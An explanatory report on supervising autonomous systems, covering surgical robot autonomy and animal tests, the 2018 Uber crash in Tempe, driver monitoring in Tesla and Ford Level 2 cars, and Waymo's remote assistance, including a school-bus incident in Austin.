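Hospitals already use many surgical robots, but most of them give the surgeon control of every movement. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, sorted the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023 into five levels of autonomy. They put 86 per cent at Level 1 and 6 per cent at Level 3. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, still uses these figures. The table's 8 per cent for Level 2 is the remainder, assuming that no cleared robot was at Level 4 or 5.

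| Level | What the robot does | Share of robots cleared, 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's movements | 86% |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out specific subtasks under supervision | 8% |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Carries out whole tasks while a surgeon watches and can intervene | 6% |
| 4. High autonomy | Carries out whole procedures with minimal intervention | 0% |
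| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without human involvement | 0% |

These figures are shares of robot models, not of operations. They also stop in 2023, so they can't show whether robots cleared since then are more autonomous. SRT-H would probably fit Level 3, but it isn't counted because it is a research system without clearance.

Other experts apply the levels differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0, an extra level for robots with no autonomy. *Surgery 4.0*, from August 2026, puts laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling, which have been routine for years, at Level 4 (high autonomy), because the machine alters the tissue by itself once the surgeon has set or approved a plan.

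Much of the disagreement is about whether a robot that carries out a fixed plan is highly autonomous. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a 2017 technical report on medical equipment that separates autonomy into four functions instead of giving it a single number: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In bone milling, the surgeon approves the plan and the robot executes it. SRT-H also selects its next action and monitors itself for mistakes, which is harder in soft tissue because the tissue changes shape when an instrument touches it.

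Krieger expects autonomy to reach patients through smaller functions first. He told Science Friday that the FDA had recently approved a camera that follows the operation by itself, and that suction and holding tissue might come next.

### Tests in living animals

Living tissue bleeds and moves with the patient's breathing, and blood or other tissue can block the camera's view. The eight pig organs had none of these problems. The team added red dye in some tests, and the robot still performed well, but the dye changed only how the tissue looked, whereas a surgeon has to find the source of real bleeding and stop it.

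The setup also removed other difficulties. In the training recordings, people had already separated the two tubes from the surrounding tissue, and a third robot arm held the organ still. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10 per cent of organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. A surgeon can't exclude a patient for that reason once the operation has started, so the robot would at least have to recognise such cases and hand them over.

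Krieger's earlier robot, STAR, operated on a live pig in 2022, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan. In July 2025, he said the next step was to test SRT-H in live pigs. The closest test since then, reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), used a different system. Its policy learned to remove a rabbit's appendix by training on recordings of surgeons using instruments with sensors attached. Controlling a two-armed robot, the policy then attempted the operation on four live rabbits in a single day.

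The policy succeeded in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, an automatic safeguard stopped the robot at handover because the left arm was in a position where the software couldn't control its joints reliably. No command from the policy had reached the tissue yet. With only four animals, the confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent.

Other recent tests in live animals used less autonomy or focused on the equipment. Surgeons at UC San Diego removed gallbladders with humanoid robots that they steered themselves. Philenews' *Το ΑΙ μπήκε στο χειρουργείο*, a Greek-language report, says they operated on two pigs and treated one small bleed immediately. Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery*, tested a controller for industrial arms by using it to grasp and pull back bowel in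 live pigs. They designed it for both remote control and autonomous policies.

None of these tests involved a human patient. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes autonomous robotic surgery as still largely confined to academic research, partly because of ethical and regulatory concerns. The evidence for learned policies that cut soft tissue is limited to tests on eight pig organs on a bench and three live rabbits.

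### Time to take over

The rabbit operations show how little time a supervisor might have to intervene. In each of the three successful cases, the policy controlled the robot for 15 to 34 seconds and spent 3.0 to 4.6 seconds cutting and sealing tissue with an electric current. A surgeon who needed five seconds to notice a mistake and take over could have been too late to stop any of the cutting. A spoken correction might not be faster, since the surgeon has to notice the problem, choose a phrase and say it before the robot can respond.

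Automatic limits can act sooner. In keyhole surgery, each instrument has to pivot around the point where it enters the body, or it will pull on the incision. The rabbit robot was set to stop if it strayed more than 5 mm from that point, and it never strayed more than 0.84 mm. But such a limit can't detect a well-controlled cut through the wrong tube. Pausing before each irreversible step would give the surgeon time to check, though it would lengthen the operation, and the surgeon could start approving steps out of habit.

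SRT-H's pauses for loading clips come before a clip or cut, so a surgeon could use them to confirm which tube the robot is about to treat. The tests with pig organs didn't measure how long a surgeon takes to notice an error or regain control, because nobody had to intervene.

### Practice and responsibility

Krieger wants robots to help surgeons with a growing number of operations, including late in the day when the surgeons are tired. A surgeon would watch the robot do part of the procedure and intervene if necessary. This would reduce physical work, but a tired surgeon would still have to pay attention. Someone who has only been watching may also be slow to respond, as drivers of self-steering cars can be.

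The surgeon would also get less practice. Suppose a surgeon removes 100 gallbladders a year and a robot does the clipping and cutting in 95 of them. The surgeon would do this stage by hand only five times, probably in the cases too difficult for the robot. Surgeons could keep their skills by doing some ordinary cases themselves or by training in a simulator. The studies of SRT-H don't show how much practice a supervisor needs, and someone who learned surgery alongside such robots might never have had much practice.

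Responsibility for a mistake is also harder to assign. With a Level 1 robot, the surgeon commands every movement, so a clip on the wrong tube is usually the surgeon's error unless the machine malfunctions. With SRT-H, the high-level policy may have chosen the wrong phrase, or the low-level policy may have carried out the right phrase badly. The surgeon may also have given a mistaken correction or failed to stop the robot in time. Lee and colleagues found that regulation hasn't kept pace with the growing autonomy of surgical robots.

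A record of the instructions would help investigators tell some of these errors apart. If it showed "move the right gripper closer to me" just before an injury, they could check whether the instruction was wrong or the arm had moved the wrong way. They would still have to decide whether a surgeon with two or three seconds to react could reasonably have prevented the injury.

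## Drivers who supervise a car that steers itself

A driver supervising a car that steers itself may have to stay alert for hours, while a surgeon watching SRT-H would have to do so for about five minutes. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, and the driver watches the road, notices when the car is about to make a serious mistake, and takes control within seconds. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) all work this way, which is Level 2 on SAE's scale of driving automation.

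The driver's guidance is worth almost nothing on most miles, because the car would do much the same thing alone. Nearly all of the guidance's value comes from a few moments when a takeover prevents a crash. A driver who would miss those moments can still have a long record of uneventful trips.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber meant the software to drive without help eventually, but during tests an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

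| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser distance sensor, detects an unknown object; software predicts it will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
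| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path, too late to steer round; software holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
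| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software didn't correctly predict her path. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also didn't account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane like a vehicle.

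Once the software recognised the danger, two rules stopped it from braking hard. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking very quickly, the software waited one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

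The delay was meant partly to let the operator take over, but no alarm sounded when it began, and her first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would have helped very little. The software also prevented braking from increasing by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Under this limit, starting to brake 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. In theory, constant braking at about 8.4 metres per second squared would have stopped the car just in time, and police tests showed that the car could brake harder than that on this road. Real brakes take time to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

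The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a British closed-course test with a dummy, a standard Volvo also either avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

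### What the operator and the company did

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34 per cent of that time looking down towards the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, for up to 6.9 seconds at a time. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

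The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the woman's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

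Uber had made the operator's job harder about five months earlier. Until then, each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person. A second person might have spotted a hazard or objected to the operator watching a television show.

The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash.

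Uber had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking and removed the second operator, relying on the remaining one to catch what the software missed. Had she been paying attention, her guidance could have saved the pedestrian's life. Because she wasn't, the car was less able to brake for a pedestrian than an ordinary Volvo.

### Why better automation is harder to supervise

Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to handle the hardest cases with little of the everyday practice that would have kept their skills up. People are also bad at watching for rare faults for long periods. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator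 training.

A driver who is steering has to keep track of how the road feels and what the traffic behind is doing, but one who only supervises can stop doing so without any immediate consequence. When the car makes a mistake, the driver has to regain that awareness while responding, possibly in fog or at a confusing junction that the software couldn't handle.

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this explanation in 1995. People made navigation decisions with help from a computer, at several levels of automation, and then had to continue alone when the computer failed. Those who had used full automation took longer to decide. They had noticed the basic information about as well as the others, but they understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to people passively receiving decisions instead of working them out. Intermediate levels, which left people with part of the decision,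 did less harm.

Complacency adds to the problem. The NTSB cites research in which people became worse at detecting automation failures as the failures became rarer. This can cancel out the benefit of a more reliable car. Suppose a car makes 10 serious mistakes in 1,000 hours, and its driver catches 95 per cent of them. On average, 0.5 mistakes get through. If engineers reduce the mistakes to one, but the driver now catches only 50 per cent, the average is still 0.5.

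These numbers are invented, and a real driver's attention might not fall that far. But NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites several studies of ordinary traffic in which drivers used phones and screens more, and looked away from the road for longer, with Level 2 systems than when driving manually.

### Does the trade-off apply outside the laboratory?

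Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They found that more automation improved performance while the automation worked, and usually reduced workload. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and had poorer situation awareness, which researchers call the "lumberjack effect" because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when automation chose actions, as a self-steering car does, rather than only analysing information.

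Jamieson and Skraaning questioned in 2020 whether the effect applies to complex professional work, since most of the evidence came from simplified laboratory tasks. When they tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator, they didn't find the expected trade-off. The operators' long training and teamwork may help them keep track of a plant even when automation runs much of it.

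Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't tested the effect properly. They criticised its choice of automation, its measure of situation awareness and its failure to measure routine performance. They also argued that the study might have had too few participants to detect a difference, and that the operators' ratings supported the effect.

The control-room results may therefore be a poor test of the trade-off, but they do give reason not to assume it always holds. They are less reassuring about cars, because most drivers have no training in supervising automation and no colleagues watching the same instruments. Plant operators also often have minutes to diagnose a fault, while a driver may have two seconds. The Tempe operator watched television while supervising the car, despite three weeks of training that included practice with dummies simulating pedestrians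 crossing the road.

### Hands on the wheel or a correct decision

Researchers usually measure takeover time from an alarm to the driver's first action, such as steering, braking or switching the automation off. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found an average of about 2.7 seconds across 129 studies. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

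Drivers take back control more slowly when nothing forces them to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over from the car in ordinary motorway traffic. When they had no other task, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The average time would therefore be a poor basis for designing a warning, because the slowest drivers take over long after the average driver does.

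Drivers who take over quickly may still drive badly at first. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, and those with less time responded sooner but generally made worse decisions. A driver can grab the wheel, for example, and swerve into a car in the next lane because they haven't checked the mirror. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of their lane position.

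The Tempe operator's last trip included one takeover prompted by an alert and one in which she had to discover the problem herself. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was switching itself off. Because the alert made clear what she had to do, she responded quickly enough, taking control three seconds later. In the crash, she looked up about one second before impact and began to steer almost a second later.

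Drivers of Level 2 cars often have to do the same, so they need time to notice a mistake in addition to the takeover times in most experiments. Suppose a stationary car becomes visible 150 metres ahead of a driver travelling at 75 mph. Hard braking takes about 72 metres, which leaves 78 metres, or 2.3 seconds, to notice the car, realise that the software won't stop and press the brake. A driver who took 2.7 seconds to do this would hit the car.

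### Autopilot's recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, can require manufacturers to recall unsafe cars. In December 2023, during a long NHTSA investigation of Autopilot, Tesla recalled about two million cars. A software update made warnings more prominent and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

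NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It had examined 956 crashes, although many were unrelated to Autopilot or had too little data. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, killing 14 people and injuring 49 in total. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most drivers in the crashes that NHTSA analysed braked or steered too late or not at all.

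These drivers had far more time than the 2.7-second average, so most of them probably weren't watching. *Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes* (The Verge Today) summarises NHTSA's finding that Tesla's driver assistance didn't do enough to keep drivers engaged. Autopilot mainly checked whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel, so a driver could pass the check by resting a hand on the wheel while looking at something else.

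NHTSA began a separate inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem, because crashes had continued after the update. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. That part is likely to work poorly against inattention, because the drivers who most need it can turn it off.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility and at red lights

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also handles city streets, so its drivers have more kinds of mistake to watch for. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which glare or something in the air, such as dust, had reduced visibility. The system relies only on cameras, and should detect when visibility is too poor for them and warn the driver.

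NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and moved to a more detailed engineering analysis, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), dated 18 March. The regulator had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those it reviewed, the software didn't recognise the poor visibility or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected the result in three of the nine. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation (NHTSA, 2026).

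Glare can affect the driver and the cameras at the same time, just as the glass cup was hard for both the robot and its operator to see. An early warning would at least prompt the driver to slow down or take over while they could still see. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have caused under-reporting, so the true number of crashes may be higher.

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns traffic violations. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reported that it covered 2.88 million cars and 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, cars reportedly ran red lights and hit other vehicles. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* still listed the red-light investigation as active when the visibility case moved to its next stage.

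When a car approaches a red light, the driver supervising it can't tell straight away whether it will stop. At 40 mph, a car that brakes comfortably has to start about 53 metres before the line, and one that brakes very hard can start at 20 metres. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake therefore has less than two seconds between the first sign of a mistake and the last chance to stop. Taking over earlier is safer, but it interrupts many stops that the car would have made correctly.

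These investigations haven't established how often Full Self-Driving makes such mistakes, because they have 58 reports but not the number of junctions the cars crossed. They do show why a driver has to know how the car normally approaches a traffic light, as well as watch the light itself.

### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night, killing one person in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. The NTSB recorded no braking or steering by the driver or the car before either impact.

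Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range its sensors might mistake a sign or bridge for a vehicle, and sudden braking could endanger the traffic behind. A separate emergency braking system could still respond at higher speeds, but Ford said it wouldn't expect that system to detect a stopped vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these. The owner's manual didn't mention the cruise control's 65 mph limit, so drivers were supervising the system without knowing one of the main situations in which they would have to act.

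The driver in San Antonio spent four of the last five seconds looking at the screen in the middle of the dashboard, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. His three glances at the road lasted 0.2 to 0.4 seconds each. The driver of the car ahead changed lanes in time to avoid the stationary vehicle, so an attentive person could have noticed it.

Ford's monitoring system warned drivers only after they had looked away continuously for five seconds, and even a brief glance at the road restarted the count. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.5 seconds and glanced back for 0.4 seconds would spend 92 per cent of the time looking away and never receive a warning.

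In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, and perhaps also by cannabis, and was driving at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. The camera classified her as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds, but investigators concluded that she was probably using her phone. They tested this by having another person hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel in a similar car. When he looked at the phone, the camera classified him as looking through the windscreen, because it couldn't see what was between the wheel and the glass.

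The NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to the distraction in both crashes. It also criticised Ford for allowing hands-free driving at high speed in work zones. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so braking from 72 mph takes more than two and a half times the distance needed from 45 mph. Ford offered a feature that adjusts cruise speed to the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to exceed the limit by as much as 20 mph.

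NHTSA's defects office also investigated the crashes, according to WardsAuto. The NTSB can only recommend changes. In its final report, it asked Ford to improve attention monitoring and require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is active. It also asked NHTSA to require better monitoring and data recording in all new Level 2 cars.

### Cameras, road limits and shared steering

Camera-based monitoring measures attention more directly than a steering-wheel sensor, but its rules determine when it warns the driver. The European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP expects a warning after three seconds of looking away. It also requires systems to detect repeated glances away from the road that total 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The driver in San Antonio looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds in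 the last 30 seconds, so he would have exceeded the 10-second limit.

An earlier warning might not have saved the other driver, though. Ford's system warned the driver in San Antonio 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and three seconds after the second warning he was looking at the screen. A warning can make a driver look at the road, but the driver may look away again or not think about what they see. A car that slowed down when the driver was repeatedly distracted would depend less on the driver changing their behaviour, but it would need to slow down without surprising the traffic behind.

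The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The requirement shows that the technology is practical, but not how many crashes it prevents. A direct test would compare crash rates over many millions of miles in otherwise similar cars with different warning rules. Counting warnings alone could mislead, since drivers may learn to glance up just often enough to avoid them.

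Limits on where a system works can prevent drivers from using it on roads it can't handle. The hands-free mode of Ford's BlueCruise works only on mapped highways, a restriction the NTSB praised. But both fatal crashes happened on roads where Ford allowed hands-free driving. The restriction didn't rule out the combination of darkness, high speed and a stationary vehicle, and a reduced speed limit in a work zone didn't switch the system off. BlueCruise's other mode, which requires hands on the wheel, works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at speeds up to 113 mph.

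Another option is to let the driver do some of the steering. Many systems hold the centre of the lane precisely and resist small movements of the wheel. With shared steering, the driver can adjust the car's position without switching the automation off, but the car follows the lane less exactly. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), whose work the NTSB cites, found that shared steering improved driver engagement. Reagan and colleagues (2025) compared two systems from the same manufacturer, the newer of which steered for longer without interruption, and found that drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with the newer one.

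Shared steering therefore gives up some of the automation's precision to keep the driver involved. This could be worthwhile if the driver notices hazards sooner, but better engagement is only indirect evidence of fewer crashes. Drivers can also touch the wheel without paying attention, and the driver in Philadelphia seems to have been resting her forearms on it while holding the phone.

Level 2 cars need constant supervision, but some owners are comfortable treating them as fully self-driving. In a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), the share of such owners ranged from 12 to 52 per cent, depending on the manufacturer. Owners who were more comfortable treating their car as self-driving also reported doing more activities unrelated to driving while at the wheel.

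The largest measured benefit in these investigations came from automatic emergency braking, which doesn't depend on the driver. In Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, it avoided 17 of 20 collisions. The Ford crashes show that such systems have limits, and a manufacturer's simulation is weaker evidence than years of road data. But emergency braking can still work when the supervisor has stopped watching, and warnings and shared steering may not be able to keep the supervisor watching.

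After the Tempe crash, Uber made several changes at once. It restored the Volvo's emergency braking, returned to two operators per car, cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, and installed cameras that alerted the operators and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Later results therefore couldn't show how much each change helped.

### What a low number of takeovers means

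If drivers rarely take over, the car may be reliable or the drivers may not be noticing its mistakes. Ignoring unnecessary takeovers,

takeovers = serious mistakes × share that the driver catches

Here are two invented cars over 100,000 miles:

| | Serious mistakes | Share caught | Takeovers | Mistakes nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable car, attentive driver | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Unreliable car, inattentive driver | 30 | 30% | 9 | 21 |

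Both cars have nine takeovers, but the unreliable car makes 21 times as many uncorrected mistakes. Most of those mistakes might still cause no harm, because the road is empty or someone else gets out of the way. Crash counts can therefore also look good for a long time.

The crash rate of a supervised car measures the car and driver together, so a low rate doesn't show how the car would perform alone or how much the driver contributed. The rate also depends on the kind of road, so a system used mostly on highways should have fewer crashes per mile than people driving everywhere. A letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found Tesla's claims about the safety of Full Self-Driving relied on weak and misleading analysis.

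Investigators also need to know whether the automation was on, and a driver's statement alone can't establish that. The NTSB couldn't have determined it for the two Ford crashes without the company's help. After a Tesla hit a house and killed a resident in June 2026, the driver told deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026).

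To tell whether drivers rarely correct a car because it is reliable or because they aren't paying attention, a company could search its recordings for uncorrected mistakes and check where the drivers were looking. It could also stage failures on a closed track and measure how many drivers catch them, although people may watch more carefully when they know they are being tested.

Uber could have used its recordings to check the operator in Tempe. Its records showed that she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands and had received an award for her performance. On her last trip, she responded to the software's alert in three seconds and logged the event on the tablet, so without the crash that trip would have looked successful too.

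## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for advice

A robotaxi has no driver to catch its mistakes, so its software has to detect when it needs help. It can then request advice from a remote employee, who may be thousands of miles away.

With remote assistance, nobody has to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, as the driver of a Level 2 car must. But the remote employee first sees each scene when the question arrives, and can't help with a danger the software hasn't detected. Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the US robotaxi market.

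### From question to answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a car handles roadworks where the cones could be closing either of two lanes. The car asks the company's remote agents which lane is closed. An agent looks at live video from the outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. The software combines the answer with its own sensor data and decides what to do. The software keeps driving the car while it waits, so the car may have stopped or may still be moving when the answer arrives.

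Agents can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, suggest a path. On one narrow, blocked street, an agent helped a car use a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid, to make room for a truck.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and their replies add some detail. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares Aurora's staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. If nobody answers a driverless truck's request, the truck makes itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars stop and propose a plan, which an agent can approve or replace, so the guidance is often just approval. According to Waymo's letter, a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car resolves most of its questions before the reply arrives. Waymo's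 cars sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed.

### Giving advice or driving from a distance

Waymo's staff can only advise the car, except that a specially trained agent can use a tool to move a stopped car off a fast road and onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Nobody had used the tool outside training when the company wrote to Markey.

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They can change the car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. According to Tesla's letter, they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and only if its software grants access. Another passage in the letter limits this to stationary cars. Remote driving is meant to get a car out of an awkward place without waiting for someone to reach it.

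Delay matters much more for remote driving than for advice. If video takes 150 milliseconds to reach a remote driver and the driver's command takes another 150 to return, a car going 10 mph travels 1.3 metres before it can respond, plus whatever distance it covers while the driver reacts. At 40 mph, it travels 5.4 metres during the same transmission delay. An adviser doesn't have to time any braking, because the car still does that, so a delay matters mainly if the scene changes before the software uses the advice.

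A remote driver also needs a continuous view of everything the car could hit, including objects close to its bumpers, while an adviser needs to see clearly what the question is about and perhaps what happened just before it.

Tesla trains its operators in the classroom and behind the wheel, and prefers people with ride-hailing experience. Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request, retrains them every six months and withdraws certification immediately after a mistake. An adviser doesn't need quick reactions at the wheel, but may need to know local traffic law. To judge whether a school bus is loading children, for example, an adviser must know what its lights and signs mean.

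### What the companies disclosed

Markey's office published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Markey is a critic of the industry, and the report relies on the companies' letters and follow-up messages, which nobody has independently checked. It includes these one-way delays between vehicles and staff, in milliseconds:

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
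|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 to staff, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

The report criticises Waymo for basing about half of its agents in the Philippines, partly because the connection is slower. But the extra 100 milliseconds is short compared with the seconds an agent needs to examine a scene and reply. Delay matters more in remote driving, which research cited in the report suggests can become dangerous at 300 milliseconds. Tesla allows remote driving but did not disclose its delay.

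Markey's office also objects that Waymo's overseas agents hold Philippine driving licences rather than US ones. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, to a team in the US.

All seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* cites this as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The ratio rules out constant remote driving, but it is weak evidence of how often cars ask for advice.

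Waymo's staffing figures don't show how often its cars ask for advice. The cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer took 20 seconds, 70 agents could give 12,600 answers an hour, about one for every two miles. If the cars needed only one answer per 1,000 miles, the same agents would give 24 answers an hour and spend nearly all their time waiting.

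The companies call the intervention rate a trade secret. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted by Futurism, thinks they keep it private because it would show how limited the cars' abilities are. A low rate, like a low number of takeovers, could mean either that a car drives well on its own or that problems go unnoticed. Markey also asked what proportion of remote sessions changed the car's plan. That figure would be a better measure of the guidance's value, but the companies withheld it too.

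Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. This drop in share suggests that its cars got better at passing these obstacles, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they ask for less help overall.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped.

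According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three other vehicles then passed the bus, and the Waymo car asked remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same. No crash occurred. The NTSB separately lists a 14 January incident involving a different bus, though some press reports give that date for this exchange.

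This account shows what happened, but the NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Markey asks in his report whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether they had seen outdated images because of a slow connection. The agent worked in Michigan, so the incident isn't evidence against using overseas staff. A delay of a fraction of a second is an unlikely explanation, because the bus was displaying its signals when the car stopped and still had its stop arms out when the car passed. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the images or misunderstood the question, but the NTSB's account gives no reason to prefer any of these explanations.

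### Can a car reject unsafe advice?

All the companies told Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, but his office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The claim is more plausible when the car's own sensors can detect the danger. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed following an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. In Austin, the agent supplied the information the software had requested, so the software had much less basis for rejecting it. The car could still have braked if it had detected a child in the road, but drivers have to stop for a school bus before any child steps out.

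One safeguard would be for the software to combine the answer with its own estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car is 70 per cent sure the bus's signals are active and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

0.7 × 0.02 ÷ (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5%

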